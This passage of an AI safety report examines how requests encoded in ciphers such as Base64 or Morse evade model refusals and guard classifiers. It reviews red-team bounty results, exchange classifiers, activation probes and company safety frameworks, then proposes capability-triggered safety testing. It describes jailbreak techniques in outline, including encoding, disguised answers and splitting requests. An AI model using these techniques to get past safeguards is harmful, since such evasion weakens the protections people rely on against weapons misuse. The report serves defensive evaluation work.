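The language of the reasoning may matter as well. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, published a small experiment in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*. It suggests that developers should translate the reasoning in their training examples as well as the prompts, because models tend to reason in the language of the prompt. This is the author's interpretation of the results, not a proof. Encoded English may be easier in this respect, since a model that decodes it can then reason in ordinary English.

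Studies of more recent methods often leave open whether the methods work on encoded requests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward safe reasoning, and improved the safety of a small Qwen3 reasoning model on two benchmarks. Its robustness tests include GCG, PAIR and TAP, three standard attacks that add strings to a request or reword it. Resistance to these attacks is not evidence that a model will recognise a harmful request in cipher.

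### Guard models trained on transformed text

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are guard models that screen both the prompts a Claude model receives and the answers it writes. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers train them. The developers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a model without safety training then produces example requests and answers of each kind. The developers multiply these examples by translating, rewording and applying known jailbreak techniques to them, sometimes several at once.

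They also train the input guard to block attempts to agree on a code with the model. This could work even for a new code, because the guard only has to detect that the user is setting one up. But the guard might also block someone inventing a cipher for a children's puzzle.

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some tried encodings. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype was far too strict for normal use and would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

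The researchers then replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding the input guard reduced the rate to 2%, and adding the output guard as well brought it to 0.5%. The participants had written these prompts to get past the guards, often by making the questions sound innocent, which helps explain why even the unprotected model gave so few harmful answers.

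A second, much more practical version used smaller guards, trained from Claude 3.5 Haiku, to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet from requests about chemical weapons. The protected model blocked over 95% of 5,681 test attacks that used techniques and text transformations absent from the guards' training, compared with 14% without the guards. Across 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The guards also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

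This is fairly strong evidence that training on many transformations helps a guard recognise new ones. The researchers excluded attacks that failed against a model without safety training, so the guards got no credit for ciphers that the model couldn't read. Training on more kinds of transformation also generally made the guards better. But the 95% figure covers ciphers, translations, rewording and other techniques together. If ciphers were only a small part of the test, the guards could have missed most of them and still reached it.

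Larger guards generalized better to unfamiliar prompts, as we would expect if a guard needs abilities similar to the main model's. But a guard may not use all its abilities when screening. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes guard models that classify text according to a policy written by the developer. These models did as well as the ordinary GPT-OSS models on exam questions in 14 languages, but OpenAI notes that the test was done in chat and did not directly measure how well they classify content in those languages. Similarly, testing whether a guard can decode Base64 when asked does not directly measure whether it will do so when screening.

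### Judging answers together with requests

An output guard that receives only the answer may be unable to interpret it. If a user has the model replace chemical names with food names, the answer will look like a recipe to anyone who hasn't read the request. Base64 is easier to handle because a guard can decode it without the request.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that testers were getting past the earlier guards by using disguised answers and by spreading harmful requests over longer, innocent-looking texts. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The researchers did not consider this loss adequate protection, because a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

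Their solution is an exchange classifier, a guard that reads the request together with the answer as the model writes it. If the request explains a code, the guard has the explanation too. Glukhov and colleagues assume in their theorem about filters that the guard lacks this explanation.

Running a capable guard on every exchange is expensive, so the later systems have two stages. A cheap first stage screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate guard. The first stage can afford many false alarms because they only trigger a second check. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the main model's internal activity. The table compares the systems, counting attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions:

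| System | Serious attacks found | Test queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two guards in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then guard | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cost clearly improved, but it is less certain that safety did. At the oldest system's rate, testers would have found about four serious attacks in 226,000 queries, so finding only two could easily be luck. The researchers also changed the rewards and questions between some tests. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two guards in sequence, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

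The final system's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, was measured over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower. But people seldom send ciphers in ordinary conversation, so a guard could refuse every harmless cipher without changing this figure much. Cunningham and colleagues do not give separate results for encoded prompts.

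### Decoding before screening

Another option is to decode the text before passing it to an ordinary guard. A program can detect likely Base64, convert it, and check whether the result is readable. The guard then classifies the request in plain English, the form it handles best. Harmless encoded text should usually get through, since the guard classifies it by content. Many programmers' Base64 strings contain pictures or keys, and a decoder could leave these alone because they do not turn into readable text.

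Sharma and colleagues used this approach for grading, with one language model converting disguised answers into plain English before another scored them. They do not describe using it to screen live conversations, so their results don't show how well it would work as a defence. In the closest trial, by Bin Safi, decoding rewritten requests first usually made small models refuse more often. That trial changed what the main model read and did not use a separate guard.

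A fixed list of decoders covers only the encodings on the list. If text has been encoded several times, the program can repeat the process until it finds readable text or reaches a limit. A separate language model used as the decoder would cover more ciphers, but it might miss some that the main model can read. Having the main model do the decoding would avoid that difference in ability, but the developer would then have to make sure that it decoded the text faithfully instead of following instructions hidden in it.

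When an agent decrypts text by running code, a guard could screen the program's output before the model reads it. In the attacks on Grok and Gemini, this would have given the filters readable text, no matter how unfamiliar the encryption was. However, the check would add delay and produce its own false alarms.

Developers would have to test a decoding guard on harmless encoded prompts to find out how often it blocks harmless text. Zhang and colleagues observe that a false-alarm rate measured on plain prompts does not apply to encoded ones. If the decoder misreads a few words, a harmless request might look suspicious, or a harmful one might look innocent.

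### Probes that read the model's internal activity

A separate guard has to decode a prompt for itself, whereas a probe starts from whatever the main model has already worked out. As the main model reads Base64, it may represent the meaning of the text in its activations, or internal numbers. A probe can use that meaning without having any decoding skill of its own. In its simplest form, it calculates

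probability of harm = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of their weights, and b is a constant. Training sets w and b, and the function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

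If a model learns a new cipher during pretraining, a probe might therefore work on that cipher without any training examples of it. The developer would still need to fit the probe to the new model, because its activations differ from the old model's. A probe also can't detect a meaning the main model has not yet decoded. If the model decodes by writing out steps or running a program, the probe has to keep running until the plain text appears. Anthropic's probe runs throughout the answer.

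The best direct evidence is He and colleagues' experiment, in which a probe trained only on plain text began to detect harmful content in ciphers once the model had learned to read them.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get past the safeguards. When the probe read all the model's layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a guard based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless science questions. The probe and the guard tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than either alone. The probe evidently picks up some information that the guard misses. That could include the meaning of encoded text, but other differences could produce the same result.

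Zhang and colleagues obtained a less favourable result on four small models. They trained a probe on plain requests and tested it on the same requests in look-alike letters. It separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but they found that this was partly because it had memorised individual requests from training. When they tested it on new requests, its AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, below its level on plain text. Ranking the requests by length alone would have scored 0.65, because the harmful ones were longer on average.

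They withdrew their original claim and do not draw a firm conclusion from the corrected scores, because they tested only 100 requests of each kind. The result could mean that the encoding weakens the model's internal signal of harm, in which case the developer probably needs more or better safety data. If a larger test found that the signal remains but the model doesn't act on it, a probe could use the signal to block the request, or further training could teach the model to refuse when the signal is present.

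## What safety evaluation triggered by a new capability would require

Before developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests in a new encoding, or give a guard a decoder for it, they have to find out that the model can read it. A capability-triggered safety evaluation is a round of safety tests that starts when developers discover a new skill like this. The leading AI companies already reassess their models when capabilities change, but they mostly look for dangerous skills, such as knowledge of weapons, rather than skills that could help users get around safeguards.

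### What prompts re-evaluation today

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a framework for testing and limiting severe risks. The current versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. These are their main rules on when to reassess a model:

| Company | Regular assessment | What prompts an extra one | Risks covered |
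|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months | Public release of a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or an internal model with much greater risks | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research |
| Google | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model | A later version with meaningful new capabilities, if these could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
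| OpenAI | Before release, with a six-monthly decision on whether to update the risk report for its most capable models | Release of an updated model, or reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed | Cyberattacks, the same four kinds of weapon, manipulation, loss of control |

None of these lists includes reading ciphers, so that skill could trigger a reassessment only indirectly. Google might count it as a meaningful new capability, but to reassess the model, the company must also believe that the skill could undermine the case for accepting the model's risks. Reading ciphers makes no difference if the model knows too little to help build a weapon, and Google treats such a model as an acceptable risk. But if the model knows enough, and the case relies on refusals and filters, a new way around them would weaken the case considerably.

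Somebody also has to notice the new skill. Google checks various versions of a model after post-training, looking at things like its size, the kinds of input it takes and its scores on general benchmarks. These checks would detect that a model had gained image input, but could easily miss that it had learned Morse code.

OpenAI's wording is broad enough to cover any skill that changes a model's risks. The company also lists new integrations with its own systems as a possible reason to update a risk report, and these could include a tool that lets the model decrypt text. But OpenAI says only that it "may" run these lighter tests, and someone must first suspect that the risks have changed.

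Anthropic's extra analyses depend on how capable a model is overall. Separately, Anthropic promises to keep its guards against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, and to keep looking for jailbreaks. An encoding that got past the guards would count against this promise, but a model learning to read that encoding would not trigger a test. In its change log, Anthropic (2026) describes a 2024 plan to update its classifiers as people discover new ways of disguising text, but these updates respond to attacks and may come only after someone has used one.

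Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's framework also serves as its public summary under the code. For models that the Act covers, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. As OpenAI applies it, the code has much the same trigger as Google's framework. A new way around safeguards could require an update, but OpenAI's examples don't mention one.

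All three frameworks also cover only severe risks. If a model began to help with petty fraud in Morse code, their triggers would probably not apply. System cards show that developers do test for such harms, but they do so under other policies.

A trigger can work quickly for dangerous skills. In August 2026, a few days of internal tests showed that Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, had improved greatly at coding and cybersecurity. The company concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It could do so because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already named the kinds of capability to watch for. Nobody has published a comparable list of input skills.

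### The objection to waiting for a jump

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They measure the companies' written commitments, which may differ from their practices. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions assessed.

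Google's earlier framework also called for a new assessment when a model had meaningful new capabilities. Stelling and colleagues objected that the frequency of testing should not depend on someone noticing a jump in capability, because by then the jump may be too large for the safeguards to handle. They recommended frequent testing at a steady pace and gave Google a score of 10% on this criterion.

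The objection holds against a company that waits to be surprised, but a trigger can supplement a fixed schedule. Naver, a South Korean company, committed to testing every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Stelling and colleagues gave it a score of 90%. A developer could likewise measure how well a model decodes encoded text on a fixed schedule, and use the result only to decide whether to run a larger set of safety tests. The larger tests would then not depend on someone noticing the new skill by chance.

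The objection is still partly right. A model can go from hardly reading an encoding to reading it well between two scheduled measurements, and the developer will then need time to respond. The developer can prepare for this by converting existing safety data into Morse code before any model needs it.

The assessment also found that no company had set a numerical limit on jailbreaks, such as a success rate below 1%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already listed. One change they might miss, according to Stelling and colleagues, is a longer context window that improves a model's learning from its prompt. Much the same change made many-shot jailbreaking possible.

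A framework can mention a subject without setting a firm rule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the research organisation METR, reports that nine of the twelve policies address how often to test and seven address how to bring out a model's full abilities. Yet Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve a score of 10% or less on testing frequency.

### Measuring input skills

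A developer could begin by listing the encodings, languages, media types, prompt lengths and tools through which a request might reach the model. For each one, the developer needs harmless prompts and a way to check whether the model understood them. This is easy for encodings, because a program can compare the model's decoding with the original text.

The developer would run these prompts on every checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that it might release or train further. With 20 encodings and 100 prompts for each, that is 2,000 responses per checkpoint.

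The developer should give the model every reasonable advantage, since an attacker can do the same. These include room to reason at length, a few worked examples, the ability to run code and the name of the encoding. Simply naming the cipher greatly raised DeepSeek-R1's score on CipherBank. The developer should also switch off output filters for this measurement and count refusals separately, so that a blocked reply isn't mistaken for an inability to read the encoded text.

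Companies have sometimes skipped such steps. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some tests had lacked chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in writing, or best-of-N, which keeps the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. OpenAI now treats the result of any single effort to bring out a skill as a lower bound on what users may get from the model.

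### Setting the threshold

The decoding rate roughly limits how much harm encoded requests can do. If a model decodes only 4% of Morse prompts, it can give relevant answers to only about 4% of harmful requests in Morse, even if it never refuses.

That may sound safe enough to ignore, but an attacker can try again. If each of 25 attempts has an independent 4% chance of success, the chance that the model reads at least one is

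1 − 0.96²⁵ = 0.64

or 64%. In practice the attempts won't be fully independent, because some texts are harder to decode than others, but a low decoding rate gives less protection than it seems to.

The threshold for further testing should therefore be low. If a developer runs the safety tests whenever a model decodes at least 5 of 100 prompts, a model with a true decoding rate of 10% would trigger them about 98% of the time. A model with a true rate of 4% would trigger them about 37% of the time, but some unnecessary testing is acceptable if it means rarely missing a real skill.

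A threshold based only on the size of the increase would be worse, because a skill that grew by three percentage points at each of ten checkpoints might never trigger it, even though the model could by then read nearly a third of the prompts.

### An illustrative case

Suppose one version of a model decodes 4 of 100 harmless Morse prompts and the next decodes 92. Chance can't explain the difference, since the 95% confidence intervals run from about 1% to 10% and from 85% to 96%. The second result is far above the threshold, so the developer runs the safety tests.

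These use 100 harmful requests and 100 matched harmless ones. The model receives each request in plain text, in readable text with the instructions that normally accompany an encoded prompt, and in Morse with the same instructions. That makes six combinations, or cells, and 600 responses. These invented results show how to read them:

| Form of request | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap |
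|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 96 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Readable text with instructions | 94 | 9 | 0.85 |
| Morse with instructions | 62 | 12 | 0.50 |

The instructions alone reduce the model's harm gap only slightly, but putting the text in Morse reduces it by another 0.35. The model still refuses many more harmful requests than harmless ones in Morse, so it recognises some of the harm. The total fall from plain text to Morse is 0.41, with a margin of error of about 0.13. One hundred requests per cell are therefore enough to detect a failure of this size, but a fall of 0.05 could easily go undetected.

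The developer next has to read the 38 Morse replies that were not refusals. Suppose 24 contain useful harmful content and the other 14 are garbled or off topic. The attack success rate is then 24%. The previous version might have scored 1% only because it couldn't read the requests, so comparing the two rates would not show whether the model had become less cautious.

The guards need the same test. Suppose a guard blocks 95 of the 100 harmful requests in plain text but only 6 in Morse, including 3 of the 24 that the model answered. The whole system still gives 21 harmful answers, and the developer knows that the guard has fallen behind the model. Measuring how often the guard decodes Morse correctly would help explain why. If it can't read Morse, it needs a decoder, and if it can, it probably needs training to use that skill when screening.

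The developer could add Morse examples to the safety training, decode prompts before the guard checks them, or do both. Blocking all Morse until the fix is ready would also work, but it would inconvenience amateur radio operators.

### From one encoding to twenty

A developer who tests 20 encodings doesn't need six new cells for each. The two plain-text cells are the same for all of them. Each encoding adds four of its own: harmful and harmless requests in readable text with that encoding's instructions, and the same requests in encoded form. The total is

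2 + (20 × 4) = 82 cells

At 100 responses per cell, that makes 8,200 responses.

These are enough to find large failures but not to establish that failures are rare. Suppose that the developer fixes the problem with Morse and then sends the new version 300 harmful Morse requests, none of which gets a harmful answer. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

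or about 5%. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% but not a rate of 1% or less. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate still consistent with no failures in n trials is 3/n:

| Trials with no failures | Failure rate the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

Showing that a model meets a 1% limit on jailbreaks, like the example Stelling and colleagues give, would thus require at least 300 harmful requests in each encoding, with no failures. Adding 200 responses to each of the 20 encoded harmful cells raises the total from 8,200 to 12,200.

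Even then, if the true failure rate were exactly 1% in all 20 encodings, about one of them would pass with no failures by chance. The calculation assumes 300 different requests. Sending 100 requests three times each gives less information, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again. The result also applies only to the kind of request tested, so an attacker who adapts the wording may succeed more often.

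### Retesting after changes

A safety result applies to one version of a model with one set of guards. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, attacked Tülu 3 8B as it was after each stage of its training. They allowed up to ten attempts per request and chose at random from eight known templates, two of which use Base64. The attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third.

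In Zhang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the harm gap for requests written in look-alike letters grew over the same three stages. The two results are compatible because the gap grew as the model refused fewer harmless requests, and because most of the eight templates rely on role play and similar tricks rather than encoding. A developer who ran only one of these tests would be misled about how training had changed the model.

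The exact success rates are less certain because the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, did poorly in that role in Bin Safi's study. The same judge scored all three stages, so the upward trend is more reliable than any single figure.

Safety training can create new weaknesses. Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared a small Qwen3 model with a version that had received extra safety training. Attacks that reword a request succeeded 75% of the time on the version with extra training, down from 98% on the original. But attacks that search for an effective string of characters succeeded 67% of the time, up from 36%. A developer who trains a model to refuse harmful requests in Morse code should therefore repeat the whole set of tests, including the plain-text ones.

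A newer version of a model can also be easier to persuade in ordinary language than the last, as Claude Fable 5.1 seems to be, so each new version needs its own plain-text results for comparison.

### Skills that nobody listed

A list of encodings can't include one that nobody has thought of. Testing on a fixed schedule doesn't solve this, because a developer can run the same incomplete list every month.

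A partial answer is to test the general ability to read encoded text. The developer could invent a new encoding for each round of tests, explain it in the prompt and measure how well the model reads it. A model that suddenly gets much better at this can read many more encodings, including some that no list would contain. Safety tests in a few of these invented encodings would show whether the model still refuses harmful requests when the encoding is unfamiliar.

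The developer can also look for signs of unlisted skills in ordinary use. If a model gives a fluent, relevant reply to text the guard can't read, it probably has a reading skill the guard lacks. Searching conversation logs for such cases raises privacy questions, and most early matches may be harmless puzzles and computer data.

Automated attackers could search much more widely than people. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding at least as many important jailbreaks internally as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached the goal in October, almost three months early, with an automated system whose results it compared with those of several months of bug bounties. The comparison covered only its safeguards against biological weapons, so the system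 may do less well on other subjects.

### Partial skills and combined encodings

Exact decoding is a strict test, so even a decoding rate of 3% could hide a useful partial skill.

To catch this, the developer can add two easier tests. In the first, the model chooses the meaning of an encoded sentence from four options, as in Bin Safi's experiment. Guessing gives 25%, so with 100 questions, 35% would be a reasonable threshold. In the second, the model receives a harmless encoded instruction, such as a request to name three rivers, and passes if it follows the instruction. The developer should run the safety tests if any of the three measures reaches its threshold.

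Testing combinations of encodings requires many more responses. Twenty encodings give 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different encodings. At four cells per pair and 100 responses per cell, testing them all would take 152,000 responses. There are 6,840 ordered combinations of three different encodings.

Random sampling makes this manageable. The developer can first drop the pairs that the model can't read, then test 30 of the rest at random, which takes 12,000 responses. If the model is unsafe in 10% of the readable pairs, the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.9³⁰, or 4%. The sample could easily miss a weakness in only one or two pairs, but it would probably reveal a general failure to handle combined encodings.

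### Skills gained after release

A model that can't decrypt a message at release may be able to a month later because someone has connected it to a program. A rule that requires tests only after further training wouldn't cover this case, since the model itself hasn't changed. Developers should measure input skills again when a model gets a new tool, a longer context window or a new kind of memory.

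The frameworks partly meet this requirement. OpenAI counts new integrations as a possible reason for an update, and it uses monitoring after release to help decide whether it needs more safeguards. Google tries to assess models with the kinds of supporting software that people are likely to use with them. But Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on having a process for spotting new kinds of risk after release.

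Developers can't see every tool their customers connect, but they can test the model with a general-purpose code tool before release, even if their own chat service doesn't offer one. A model that refuses harmful requests after decrypting them with that tool will probably also refuse them when using a customer's version. The developer's filters may not catch these requests, because a customer's program can decrypt text where those filters don't run.

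Models with downloadable weights are harder still, since anyone can teach them a new cipher and nobody can recall the copies. He and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B offers a method the developer can try before release, which is to teach a copy of the model several ciphers and then run the safety tests on that copy. The result would indicate whether refusals are likely to survive such training, although an attacker could also train the refusals away directly.

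Developers of agents that write their own skills need to test the agents' saved files as well as the model. They could regularly run the standard harmless tasks with a sample of users' skill libraries, if the users agree.

### Cost

Testing small models takes little computing time. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters, a run of 200 requests with up to ten attempts each took between half an hour and an hour on one graphics card. At no more than 2,000 responses per run, 8,200 responses would take at least two to four hours, and somewhat longer in practice because many of the runs stopped early when an attack succeeded. Attacks that search for strings of characters took between three and ten hours per run.

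Suppose a large model that reasons before it answers uses 2,000 tokens per response, at $25 per million tokens. The full set of 8,200 responses would then cost $410. Long reasoning or heavy tool use might multiply this by ten or more, but it would still be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

Human review would cost more, since reading 8,200 replies at one minute each would take about 137 hours. An AI judge can do most of this work, but someone should check a sample from every cell, including replies the judge labeled harmless. Checking ten replies per cell would mean reading 820, which would take about 14 hours.

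Rushing evaluations also has drawbacks. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its main capability tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. It had just finished one round three days late to improve the tests. This is a reason to keep the frequent measurements simple and automatic, and to save the more careful work for cases where they detect something.

The biggest drawback may be delay. If a test finds a serious problem shortly before release, the company has to choose between postponing the release and accepting the risk. Measuring decoding at early checkpoints as well as on the finished model would give the company more time.

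### Who decides

At present the companies mostly decide for themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and an independent trust receive the decision, and must approve it if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but Stelling and colleagues point out that the company's leaders can act without it.

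Whoever decides, the company should write down the rule before it sees the results. It might hold back a release if the harm gap in any readable encoding is more than 0.15 below the plain-text gap, or if a test can't rule out a failure rate above 1%. It should also fix the judge and the scoring method in advance, because a different threshold can change which of two models looks safer, as it did in Franco's tests of Claude. Any such numbers will be somewhat arbitrary, but without them a company under pressure to release can explain away almost any result.

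The law may discourage companies from being so specific. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. Companies can more easily break a precise promise than a vague one, so the fines give them a reason to stay vague unless regulators also require a minimum level of detail.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside AI companies. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei also wants to block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. This resembles safety-capability parity, applied to a whole company's precautions.

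Anthropic announced at the same time that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A leading company can evidently hold back a model for safety. But according to Ortutay, Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted the delay, so it doesn't appear to have been triggered by a new capability.

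Outside evaluators would have a particular advantage in testing encodings because they could keep half of the list secret and change it for each round. A developer who knows which 20 encodings are on the list can train the model on those and score very well without making it safer on any others. The evaluator would also need the freedom to publish bad results, but Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised not to interfere with outside findings.
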